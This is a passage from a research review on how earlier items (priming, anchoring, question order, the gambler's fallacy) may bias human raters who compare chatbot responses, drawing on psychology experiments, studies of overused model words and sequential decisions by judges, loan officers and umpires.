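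*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) examines reading speed and judgement in the same experiment, using a diffusion model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one answer. People read repeated questions faster and were biased towards judging them true. Evidence for "true" also built up faster, but only when the analysis included reading time, perhaps because people begin weighing a statement while they are still reading it. Faster reading and the change in judgement occurred together, which fits the fluency account but does not prove that one causes the other.

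A competing explanation, the *referential theory*, is that repetition strengthens the connections between the ideas in a statement, so that they seem to belong together. On this account, two statements about the same road and country will not support each other, even if they share words, when they connect the road to the country in incompatible ways.

Fluency, or how easily a stimulus is processed, may explain only a small part of the rise in liking. Mrkva and Van Boven asked participants how much each stimulus had stood out, how easy it was to process and how uneasy it made them feel. They estimated that standing out accounted for about three times as much of the rise in liking as ease of processing did. Those estimates depend on people's reports of their own mental processes, which may be inaccurate.

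Ease of reading can also be a merit. If a rater prefers an explanation of tides because its sentences are clear, the label records something developers want to know. The label is misleading only if the explanation was easy to read for a reason outside the text, for example because the previous item used the same technical terms.

### Concept priming

In *concept priming*, an idea that comes to mind during one task influences a judgement or action in another. Srull and Wyer (1979) gave people sets of four words and asked them to underline three that made a sentence. For example, "leg break arm his" gives "break his leg" or "break his arm". For some participants 80 per cent of the sets produced hostile sentences, and for others 20 per cent. Participants then took part in what seemed to be a separate study, in which they read about a man called Donald, whose behaviour could come across as hostile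 or merely firm, and rated his character. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10.

If effects of that size were common, a single aggressive response could seriously distort the next few labels. McCarthy and colleagues (2018) organised a registered replication, in which laboratories agree on the procedure and analysis in advance and the journal publishes the results whatever they are. The main analysis included 22 laboratories and 5,610 participants. Hostile sentences raised Donald's hostility rating by 0.08 points, less than a thirtieth of the original effect. Participants' ratings of a list of ambiguous behaviours differed by 0.08 points in the opposite direction. McCarthy and colleagues concluded that the procedure does not produce a routinely detectable effect.

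Other concept priming effects have also replicated poorly. In a project known as Many Labs, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They found almost no evidence that seeing an American flag makes people more conservative, or that seeing money makes them more supportive of the existing social system.

A more favourable review by Dai and colleagues (2023) combined 862 effect sizes from 351 studies of whether incidental primes influence behaviour. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations and changed little after adjustment for publication bias. However, such adjustments cannot undo every choice researchers made about which measures and analyses to report, whereas researchers running a registered replication commit to those choices beforehand. The review also covered behaviour rather than evaluation. The result from McCarthy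 and colleagues is therefore the better guide to how people judge an ambiguous passage of text. Some behavioural effects may still be real, particularly when the prime fits a goal the person already values.

These failures do not undermine semantic priming of word recognition, even though both are called "priming". In a lexical decision experiment, each person responds to hundreds of targets, usually within about a second of the prime, and researchers can average these responses. In the Donald experiment, each participant rated one man, and researchers compared different groups of people, so differences between individuals added much more noise.

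The Donald experiment also requires more steps than word recognition experiments do. The hostile sentences must bring hostility to mind, and the idea must stay there while the participant reads new instructions and a story. The participant must then apply it to Donald, and it must influence the rating despite everything the story says about him. Word recognition experiments test only the first step. They can therefore show reliable priming without showing that the later steps will occur, and a failure at a later step does not cast doubt on their results.

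### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen earlier. Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known experiment on it in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune that was secretly rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65.

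Anchoring is among the most reliable effects in psychology when participants have to compare the anchor with the quantity they are about to estimate. Many Labs included four anchoring questions of this kind, such as one about the height of Mount Everest, and all four produced larger effects than the original study. Numbers that merely happen to be nearby have much less influence. Shanks and colleagues (2020) examined the claim that people expect to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, and found little evidence for incidental anchors of that sort. A number mentioned in the previous response is more like the restaurant's name than like an anchor that participants have to compare with their estimate.

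A rater's own previous score, which PRISM's sliders hid, is a more plausible anchor. An anchor may bring matching evidence to mind, so that people see the item differently. Frederick and Mochon (2012) argue that it often changes only how people use the response scale. In their experiments, people who had just estimated the weight of a much smaller animal gave a lower figure for a giraffe, presumably without imagining a smaller giraffe. If raters' scores shift in that way, pairwise choices may be largely unaffected.

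### Question order in surveys

Survey researchers study order effects by asking the same questions in different orders to random halves of a sample. In one of the classic experiments, Schuman and Presser asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. The share who said yes was 61 per cent when this question came first and 48 per cent when it followed a question about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect. Not wanting another child probably seems a weaker reason beside a serious medical one, which would make this a contrast effect.

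Their other well-known example shows the opposite effect. In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley found that only 36 per cent of Americans would let Communist reporters into the United States to report the news as they saw it. This rose to 73 per cent among people who were first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. Most people wanted access for American reporters, and after saying so, they found it harder to refuse Communist reporters the same right. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller gap, 55 against 75 per cent. Many Labs reproduced the effect with North Korea in place of Russia.

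Item order affects scores on scales as well as answers to single questions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) mention in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that rearranging the items in one anxiety questionnaire raised people's scores. They cite this research as a reason to expect similar effects when raters label text.

The famous examples of order effects in surveys involve closely related questions, and a typical survey contains many pairs of questions that have no noticeable influence on each other. A rating session with randomly chosen prompts will contain few pairs as closely matched as the two questions about reporters.

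### When to expect assimilation and when to expect contrast

Bless and Schwarz use the *inclusion/exclusion model* to predict which way an earlier item will move the next judgement. They propose that a person evaluating something forms a mental picture of it and of a standard to compare it with. Information that becomes part of the picture of the thing produces assimilation, while information the person leaves out may become part of the standard and then produces contrast.

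Schwarz and Bless tested the idea with political scandals. Germans who had just thought about politicians involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, because the disgraced politicians belong to that group. But they trusted other individual politicians more, because one politician is not part of another, so the disgraced ones could serve only as a low standard for comparison.

According to Bless and Schwarz, people leave information out of a judgement for three main reasons. They may suspect that it came to mind only because of something irrelevant, decide that it does not belong to what they are judging, or feel that using it would be inappropriate in the conversation. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) demonstrated the third reason by asking people about their marriages and their lives as a whole. The correlation between the two answers was 0.32 when the life question came first.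 It rose to 0.67 when the marriage question came first, because people then had their marriages in mind when they assessed their lives. But it fell to 0.18 when an introduction presented the two questions as a pair. People apparently took the second question to be about the rest of their lives, since they had already reported on their marriages.

In a rater's queue, the previous response usually answers a different prompt and is clearly separate from the current one. The model therefore predicts contrast, so an excellent answer makes the next one look worse. Assimilation becomes more likely if the rater regards both responses as evidence about the same source. For example, if the screen shows that one chatbot wrote both, and the rater has just caught it inventing a reference, the rater may read its next answer with more suspicion. The model also implies that assimilation is weaker when people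 have plenty of other information about what they are judging, and a complete response provides far more information than a survey question.

The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because a researcher can explain almost any result after the fact by saying that people included or excluded the earlier information. The experiments on scandals and marriage are more convincing because the researchers changed something that should affect inclusion and predicted the direction of the effect beforehand. A comparable test for preference data would vary whether raters believe that successive responses come from the same chatbot.

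### Ranking the effects

The table lists the effects from most to least established. The last column ranks the tasks by how closely they resemble comparing two written responses, with 1 the closest. Both rankings are matters of judgement, particularly in the middle.

| Effect | State of the evidence | What people judged | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Large and reliable after an explicit comparison; doubtful for incidental numbers | An unknown quantity | 4 |
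| Illusory truth | Reliable, about 0.37 standard deviations; about 0.10 if people judged truth at first reading | The truth of single sentences | 2 |
| Survey question order | Reliable for certain pairs of related questions; size and direction vary | Opinions on short questions | 1 |
| Mere exposure | Many positive results with unfamiliar stimuli; no effect in four experiments with faces | Invented words, characters, faces | 5 |
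| Concept priming | Original effect on evaluation almost absent in a large replication | A person described in a short story | 3 |

Survey questions come closest to the rater's task because respondents read some text and give an opinion that has no correct answer, just after doing the same for another item. Illusory truth experiments also use text, but people judge one sentence at a time and only for truth, whereas a rater weighs accuracy against qualities such as clarity and tone. The Donald experiment has the longest text of the five, but participants judge the man it describes rather than the quality of the writing. Anchoring would be a closer match for raters who give numerical scores than for those who choose the better response. No one in these experiments chose between two long answers to the same question.

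## How model-written text differs from the stimuli of priming experiments

Researchers who study priming choose their stimuli to isolate one influence at a time, but raters judge whatever text the language models wrote, so many influences affect them at once.

| | Typical priming experiment | Rating session |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an item | One word or picture, sometimes a sentence | A passage, often of 50 to 100 words or more |
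| Control over words | Researchers choose each word and know how common it is and what people associate with it | The prompt and the model determine the words |
| Time on an item | A fraction of a second for the prime, about half a second for the response | Roughly 15 seconds for a short response, with many words skipped |
| Repetitions | Fixed in advance, usually between 1 and 27 | Unplanned; none for most unusual words, dozens for stock ones |
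| Overlap between successive items | None, a chosen relation, or exact repetition | High between responses to one prompt, low between unrelated prompts |
| Task | A quick decision, usually with a correct answer | A choice between two texts, often with no correct answer |

### Length, time and control

The reading times in the table come from an eye-tracking experiment in *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025). Its 24 participants read a prompt and then two responses in turn, and chose between the responses. The responses averaged 58 words. Readers skipped about half the words and made 0.78 fixations (pauses of the eye) per word, and the first fixation on a word lasted 0.34 seconds on average. At that rate a response takes about 15 seconds to read, or 100 times as long as the prime in the Semantic Priming Project stayed on the screen. The paper calls the responses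 model-generated but also describes their source, the OpenAssistant dataset, as human-generated, so the figures show how people read chatbot-style answers that may or may not have been written by a model.

Raters do not always read every phrase on the screen. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track the gaze of 59 online workers as they questioned chatbots about topics they had chosen. On average, the workers paid most attention to the early part of a response. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the response. More raters will therefore read a stock opening than a stock closing, and counting how often a phrase appears in the queue will overstate how often raters read it.

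Experimenters can exclude unwanted connections between stimuli far more strictly than any rating project could. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, studied *structural priming*, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure after encountering it. They tested language models on 15,000 sentence pairs per condition. In the baseline condition, the two sentences shared no words, not even "the", and people's word associations did not link them. Other conditions added one kind of overlap at a time, such as shared nouns or shared verbs. Two chatbot responses to one prompt share nouns, verbs, small words and topic all at once, so researchers cannot tell from a rater's reaction which kind of overlap caused it.

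The length of responses also makes semantic priming less likely to carry over from one to the next, because it seldom outlasts a few intervening words. A rater looks at about 28 words in a 58-word response, so any activation from a particular word should have faded by the middle of the next response. Repetition priming is therefore the more plausible carry-over effect for words and phrases that recur.

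### How similar model responses are to each other

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much model responses repeat one another. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings match.

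When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, even though Jiang and colleagues had used settings that sampled words with considerable randomness. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61 per cent of pairs of responses still exceeded 0.8.

Responses from different models were still similar, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models produced 1,250 responses that formed two main clusters, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Two models from the same developer wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

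Pairs drawn at random from the whole pool had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this range is only a guide to the scale. Two answers to the same question share a topic no matter who writes them, so a fair baseline would be answers from many people to the same request. The study therefore shows that the responses are alike, but not how much more alike they are than human answers would be.

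These numbers imply that a rater sees most of the overlap between the two responses to the same prompt. Those responses may be close to paraphrases, while the next prompt brings a new topic. The overlap across prompts is mostly in style, such as a favourite transition or a habit of ending on an uplifting note.

Similarity between responses also makes for close comparisons. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, and the raters often disagreed about which was better. Chang and colleagues found that reward models working from the text alone predicted workers' choices about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. They attribute this to capable models making few obvious errors on topics the workers did not know well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small context effect matters most when the two responses have similar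 scores. An effect that adds 0.1 points to a response's score raises its chance of being chosen from 50 to 52.5 per cent when the scores are equal, but only from 95.3 to 95.7 per cent when that response is already three points ahead.

Human preferences may be one cause of the uniformity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research that traces the narrowing of model text partly to preference data in which raters favour familiar text, a pattern known as *typicality bias*. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which the first stage of fine-tuning preserved variety and training on preferences then reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to a more specific cause, 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training. Raters' preference for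 familiar text is therefore one explanation among several, and that preference could come from a lifetime of reading as easily as from the previous hour of rating.

### Overused words and borrowed wording

Some of the repetition is of single words, and the best-known example is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They identified 21 words, including "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing", that had become much more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did.

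To find out when models acquire such habits, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue the same abstracts. One was the base version, and the other had been trained further, including on preferences. The further-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, an increase of more than 8,000 per cent. That percentage is imprecise because the base version's rate reflects only one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words.

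Although these rates are high for a language model, a rater will seldom see any one of the words. Someone who reads 400 responses of 100 words each will see "nuanced" about twice and "underscore" about five times. In a session like PRISM's, with about 49 responses of up to 50 words, most raters would not see "nuanced" at all. Repetition priming requires a word to recur, and most of the notorious words do not recur enough within one session.

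Language models use some plain words more often than human authors do. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, gave six model families the first halves of 42,000 abstracts and compared their continuations with the real second halves. They checked whether each word appeared in a 50-word window of the text. The share of windows containing "furthermore" was 7.7 percentage points higher for the fully trained models than for human authors, and the share containing "crucial" was 5.3 points higher. Over 400 responses, that comes to about 31 extra windows containing "furthermore".

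They also estimated how much of this overuse arose after the base stage. If H, B and I are the shares of windows containing a word in text by humans, base models and fully trained models, the score is

min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

Suppose a word appears in 10 per cent of human windows, 12 per cent of base-model windows and 20 per cent of fully trained windows. The fully trained figure is 10 points above the human figure and 8 above the base-model figure. The score is the smaller increase, 8 points, minus the base model's 2 points of overuse, which gives 6. On this measure, almost all the overuse of "furthermore" appeared after the base stage (7.5 points), whereas base models already overused "suggest" by 9.6 points. The score cannot isolate the effect of human preferences on the later shift, because the further training also taught the models to follow instructions.

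Models also reuse wording and structure from the text they are given. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven base models complete sentences after reading a prime. For example, a model might read that someone "gave a toy to a man" and then have to continue "The student sent the". The models used the prime's structure more often than they did after no prime, an unrelated type of sentence, or the alternative structure ("gave a man a toy"). The effect was usually stronger when the second sentence was about a character from the first.

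Completions that repeated the structure also repeated more of the words. For one model, Phi-2, a standard measure of shared word sequences rose from 4.3 to 6.7 for unrelated sentences and from 5.1 to 10.1 for linked ones. Pucci and colleagues do not claim that the repeated structure caused the repeated words. They tested one English construction, in models without chatbot training. Jumelet and colleagues found that shared words made structural priming stronger and more even in all the models they tested, including several chatbots.

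These experiments prime the model rather than the person. They matter for raters because a response that borrows from its prompt contains words the rater has just read. If one response closely repeats the prompt's wording and the other rephrases it, the first may be easier to read and may also seem more relevant. A rater could prefer it for either reason.

### Whether raters prefer the overused words

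Juzek and Ward have twice tested whether people prefer text that contains overused words. For the 2024 experiment, they recruited 201 people in India through an online platform, as a rough stand-in for the workforce that trains chatbots. ChatGPT rewrote short abstracts twice, once with at least three of the 21 overused words and once with none. Participants saw the two versions side by side, in random positions, and picked the one they preferred. Each participant judged 20 pairs, but only five compared a version with overused words to one without. Ten were distractors in which neither abstract had overused words, and the other five checked attention and language skills.

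After exclusions, 1,822 ratings remained, 607 of them on critical pairs. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts *without* overused words, but the difference from the distractors was not significant (p = 0.174). While preparing the materials, Juzek and Ward had noticed that ChatGPT kept putting "delve" in the first sentence, so they analysed those pairs separately. Participants chose the version without overused words in about 58 per cent of the "delve" pairs, significantly more often than chance (p = 0.023). In the other pairs they slightly preferred the version with overused words, but not significantly (p = 0.651).

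The materials make this result hard to interpret. ChatGPT had to include the required words even when they did not suit the content. If a study did not outperform anything, adding "surpasses" makes its abstract worse, and participants may have rejected the poor fit rather than the word. They may also have recognised "delve" as a sign of AI writing, since people were already joking about the word.

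The 2025 experiment avoided forcing words into the text. Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from a list of keywords. Juzek and Ward kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained the most notorious words, including "delve". They scored the rest by adding up how much more often the fully trained Llama used each word than its base version did. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring versions 1.7, and their lengths were nearly identical.

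Of the 400 people recruited, 90 per cent were from Africa and the rest from South-East Asia. Each judged 20 critical pairs in random order, with left and right positions also random. Almost half were excluded because they failed attention checks, answered too fast or did too few items, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version rich in overused words 52.4 per cent of the time.

In Bradley-Terry terms, that preference corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 points. It is statistically significant in a standard test (p < 0.01), but this test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person supplied about 19 of them and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and pairs. Its estimate is again 52.4 per cent, but the very small p-value they report is for a comparison with zero, not with 50 per cent,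 which would mean no preference. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce, so the preference is plausible but not firmly established.

When the high-scoring version in a pair contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6 per cent of the time, against 54.5 per cent in the remaining pairs. Judging by the averages, about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" seemed to do. But "nuanced" alone adds 8.3 points to a version's score, more than the average total for a high version, so the pairs containing it also had unusually wide score gaps. The data therefore don't show whether participants disliked the word itself or were reacting to heavily loaded text.

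Both experiments measure a *lexical preference*, a tendency to choose text with certain words in it. They do not measure priming, because the researchers did not vary what participants had read beforehand. Demonstrating priming would require showing that people who had recently read "nuanced" reacted to it differently from people who had not. A participant who prefers "underscore" on the twentieth pair may have preferred it just as much on the first. Juzek and Ward offer several explanations that do not involve the session. Their participants may use such words as a quick sign of quality when skimming unfamiliar text, or may prefer them because they are young, since most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared. Another popular theory is that the words are ordinary in the English of the countries where raters live, but the 2024 paper found no support for it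 in a collection of regional varieties.

### Reading time and preference

If ease of reading makes people prefer a response, raters should read preferred responses faster. In the closest test, by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, readers spent about a fifth of a standard deviation more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation for pairs on which all readers agreed.

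Word length cannot explain why people read the preferred responses faster, because those responses had longer words on average, and longer words usually take more time to read. Response length might explain it, since preferred responses also contained more words and people may skim a long text faster than a short one. The "preferred" labels came from the original OpenAssistant dataset and were made by other people. Because the result links one group's reading speed to another group's choices, some of the difference probably lies in the text. A program that predicts reading times from the words alone also predicted longer times for the rejected responses, although that difference was smaller and disappeared when the analysis covered only the unanimous cases. Clear writing could produce this pattern without any influence from earlier items.

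Chang and colleagues report an apparently opposite result, that their workers tended to spend more total time on the responses they liked. But a person who likes a response is more likely to finish it, and can do so while moving quickly from word to word. Adding eye and mouse movements to a reward model raised its accuracy from 55 to 64 per cent, so these movements contain information about preference. In both datasets, though, the direction of causation is unclear, because liking a text can change how a person reads it.

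*EMTeC* (Bolliger, Haller and Cretton, 2024) contains the eye movements of 107 native English speakers reading texts by three language models. The texts are certainly model-written, and the recordings are far more precise than a webcam's, but the participants were reading rather than choosing between responses. A test of fluency as a carry-over effect would need to vary how often a reader had already met a phrase, and none of these datasets was designed to do that.

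### What hundreds of similar responses might do to a rater

Consider a rater who has read 300 responses, many of which use the same stock phrase. In the next pair, only one response uses it. The Bradley-Terry model can include the effect of the phrase as an extra term:

P(rater prefers the response with the phrase) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + w(n)))

Here d is the difference in score due to everything except the phrase, n is the number of times the rater has met the phrase in the session, and w(n) is the value the rater places on it after n encounters. The rater has a lexical preference if w(0) is not zero, and there is a carry-over effect if w changes as n grows. Research on repeated exposure supports three different predictions about how w changes.

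The first is that the rater comes to like the phrase, so w(n) rises, quickly at first and then more slowly, as mere exposure and processing fluency would predict. Reward models show a similar pattern. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that all ten reward models tested gave higher scores to more common English words on a prompt about the "best" thing, and seven did so even when the prompt asked for the "worst". The paper compares this to mere exposure, and the pattern remained when the researchers allowed for common words being more positive. But it concerns how common a word is in the language, not how often a rater has just seen it, and the reward models may have learned it from ordinary text before training on any preference labels.

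There are also reasons to expect familiarity to affect raters less than participants in laboratory experiments. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) reports that mere exposure has more effect when the stimulus is identical than when it is similar, and the most effect when people see it for less than a second. Chatbot responses are mostly similar rather than identical, and raters spend many seconds on each. Stock phrases repeated word for word are the most likely exception.

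Alternatively, the phrase becomes irritating, so w(n) falls and may turn negative. The reactions to "delve" and "nuanced" fit this prediction, but they are equally consistent with participants having learned elsewhere that such words suggest AI writing. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared ratings of text and audio, found that longer sessions did not reduce data quality. This is only weak evidence against irritation, because raters who all tire of the same phrase could still agree with one another.

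Priming may also have no net effect, so that w(n) stays at w(0). A rater who reads half the text of 300 responses, each 58 words long, sees about 8,700 words. Each word may slightly prime the rater for others, and these effects could be too numerous and scattered to favour either response.

An experiment could separate these predictions by controlling n. Researchers would randomly assign raters to read earlier responses that contained the phrase 0, 5 or 50 times but were otherwise the same. All the raters would then judge the same pairs, in which only one response used the phrase. If raters chose that response more often as n increased, the result would support familiarity; if they chose it less often, it would support irritation. If the share choosing it rose at 5 and fell at 50, both predictions would hold, but at different stages. Random assignment would prevent what raters had already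 heard about AI writing from biasing the comparison.

A null result could mean that competing words had masked the effect or that raters did not care about the phrase. Shortening the responses would help to distinguish these explanations. If competition is the reason, the effect should appear when each response is a single sentence and shrink as the responses get longer. Eye-tracking could also show whether raters read the phrase faster after many encounters. Faster reading with no change in choices would mean that the phrase had become easier to process without affecting their verdicts.

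Such an experiment would need about 6,800 judgements in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 52.4 per cent between them, and more if each person contributed many judgements. The 2025 word-preference experiment had 4,039 judgements in total.

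## Statistical records of judgements made one after another

Carry-over effects can also show up in ordinary records of people's decisions, if the records keep the decisions in order. Courts, sports leagues and projects that pay people to label text have such records. The largest contain more than a million judgements, enough to detect a shift of one percentage point. In most of them, no experimenter chose the previous item, so researchers have to rule out other reasons why neighbouring judgements might be related.

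### The lagged regression

The usual method is a *lagged regression*, which predicts each judgement from the one before it while holding the quality of the current item fixed:

judgement(t) = k + b × judgement(t − 1) + c × quality(t) + noise

t is the item's place in the series, k is a constant, c measures how closely judgements follow quality, and b measures the carry-over effect. If raters judge each item on its merits and the items arrive in random order, b should be close to zero. Judgements move towards the previous one if b is positive, which is assimilation, and away from it if b is negative, which may be contrast but has at least one other possible cause.

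For yes-or-no decisions, b is the change in the probability of a yes when the previous answer was yes instead of no. Suppose half of all answers are yes and b is −0.05. An average item then gets a yes 52.5 per cent of the time after a no, and 47.5 per cent of the time after a yes. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, give a formula for the share of decisions that such an effect reverses. If p is the overall share of yes answers, the share reversed is

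−2b × p(1 − p)

In the example this comes to 2.5 per cent. Even a clearly detectable b therefore leaves most decisions as they were.

### How unbiased judgements can look biased

A positive b can appear even when raters ignore the previous item. Suppose one rater approves 80 per cent of items, another approves 20 per cent, and a researcher pools equal numbers of their decisions. An approval will follow an approval 68 per cent of the time, but follow a rejection 32 per cent of the time. The regression gives b = 0.36 only because a decision that follows an approval is more likely to be the lenient rater's. A single rater whose standard slowly changes can produce the same pattern, because neighbouring judgements are made to similar standards.

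Clusters of similar items also raise b. If a queue contains twenty responses from a weak model and then twenty from a strong one, most scores will be similar to the one before. Holding quality fixed solves this only if the researcher has a good measure of quality.

Comparing each decision with the rater's own average corrects for lenient and harsh raters, but in a short series it also introduces a false negative correlation between decisions. If one of six decisions is above the average of the six, the other five must average below it. Measured this way, any two of six independent decisions have a correlation of −0.2, while any two of 100 have a correlation of −0.01. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate a rater's leniency mainly from decisions other than the current one.

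### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three groups of professionals. The first group was judges in US asylum courts. The courts assign cases at random, and each judge normally hears them in order of arrival, so a judge cannot arrange for a weak case to follow a strong one. The analysis covered 150,357 decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013.

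Across all these decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. But some judges accept or reject nearly everyone from a given country, so they have little room to alternate. Without these judges, the effect was 1.1 points. It rose to 3.3 points when the two cases also fell on the same day and were of the same type, meaning that both applicants had applied on their own initiative or both were resisting deportation. An effect of that size is enough to reverse about 1.6 per cent of decisions. Judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two denials.

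Granting asylum to one applicant lowered the next applicant's chances by about 6 percentage points when the two had the same nationality, and by about 2 points when they did not. The effect was weaker among judges with more than eight years' experience. No one knows which asylum decisions were correct, so these results depend on the random assignment of cases and on adjustments for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum.

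The loan data came from an experiment in India by Cole, Kanz and Klapper. Experienced loan officers judged real past applications in sessions of six, and the researchers knew how each loan had turned out. Officers who were paid the same amount for every loan they approved, good or bad, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Among those who approved between 30 and 70 per cent of applications in their other sessions, the difference was 23 points, which implies that the order of the applications reversed about 9 per cent of decisions. When pay depended on accuracy, the effect fell to about 5 points in this group and was undetectable among officers as a whole.

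The design of the experiment could have produced a negative b. The researchers had tried to give every session four good loans and two bad ones. After a good loan, three of the remaining five are good (60 per cent), and after a bad loan, four of the remaining five are good (80 per cent). An officer who recognised every loan correctly would therefore have b = −0.2 without any bias. Chen and colleagues controlled for the true quality of the current loan, which reduced the effect only from 8 points to 7. Officers might still have worked out that the sessions were balanced and used this to guess, although the researchers had told them that the loans were randomly selected from a large pool, and the effect was weakest when correct guesses paid most. Labelling projects that give every rater a fixed mix of good and bad items can produce a negative b in the same way.

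Baseball provides the best measure of quality, because a tracking system records where each pitch went. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone and a ball if it did not. In about 1.5 million such calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike, comparing pitches in the same location. The reduction was 2.1 percentage points if they had just called two strikes in a row, with no other pitch in between. Clustering cannot explain this, because pitchers were slightly more likely to throw a true strike after a called one, which pushes b upwards.

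The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones. The Bradley-Terry model implies that context similarly affects preference labels most when the two responses have similar scores.

### The gambler's fallacy and contrast

Chen and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the *gambler's fallacy*, the mistaken belief that a random series evens out quickly, so a coin is due to land on tails after several heads. A judge who has just granted two applications may expect the third to be weak, and this expectation can decide a close case.

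Contrast would also produce a negative b. In the gambler's fallacy, a person forms an expectation before seeing the next item, whereas in contrast the person finds the item worse after comparing it with the last one. A rater who has approved three responses in a row may start reading the fourth believing that it probably contains a mistake. Another may start without that expectation but find the fourth clumsy compared with the elegant third.

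One way to separate contrast from the gambler's fallacy is to add the quality of the previous item to the regression. If contrast is responsible, an outstanding item should lower the next judgement more than one that barely earned approval. In the court and loan data, the previous decision affected the next one but the quality of the previous case did not reliably do so, which favours the gambler's fallacy. The test is not conclusive, because the researchers could measure quality only roughly, and the decision itself may have been a better guide to how good the case had seemed. Umpires were slightly more likely to call the next pitch a ball after an obvious strike than after a less obvious one. Contrast would explain that, but so would the gambler's fallacy if people expect a reversal more strongly when they are sure of the previous outcome.

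Chen and colleagues have better evidence against informal quotas. Compared with two denials in a row, a grant in the previous case lowered the chance of another by 3.7 percentage points, while a grant only in the case before that had no detectable effect. A judge aiming to grant a certain share of applications should respond the same way to a grant in either case.

The gambler's fallacy and contrast would affect preference labels differently. A rater who commits the gambler's fallacy might be reluctant to choose the left-hand response after choosing it four times in a row. If the software has randomised the positions, this reluctance adds errors but does not favour any kind of writing. Contrast depends on the quality of the earlier responses, so it would systematically lower the scores of whatever tends to follow excellent ones. These are inferences from the mechanisms, since none of the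 three groups was comparing texts.

### Scores in sport and in exams

Sports judges' scores can shift towards or away from the score of the previous performance. Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found assimilation in gymnastics, where a gymnast's score tended to move towards the score of the gymnast before. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, which covers the 2012 and 2016 Games, found the opposite effect, contrast, in which pairs of divers gained from following a poor performance and lost from following a strong one. The explanation offered for both results is that judges assimilate when they notice similarities between two performances and contrast when they notice differences.

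Gymnastics scores are particularly vulnerable to false effects. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) reports that coaches order their teams by ability, with the best gymnast last, because judges tend to avoid extreme scores early in a competition. Neighbouring gymnasts are then similar in ability, so even fair scores would be positively correlated. The accuracy of an assimilation estimate therefore depends on how accurately each gymnast's actual performance is measured. The diving result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since clustering by ability would push b in the opposite direction.

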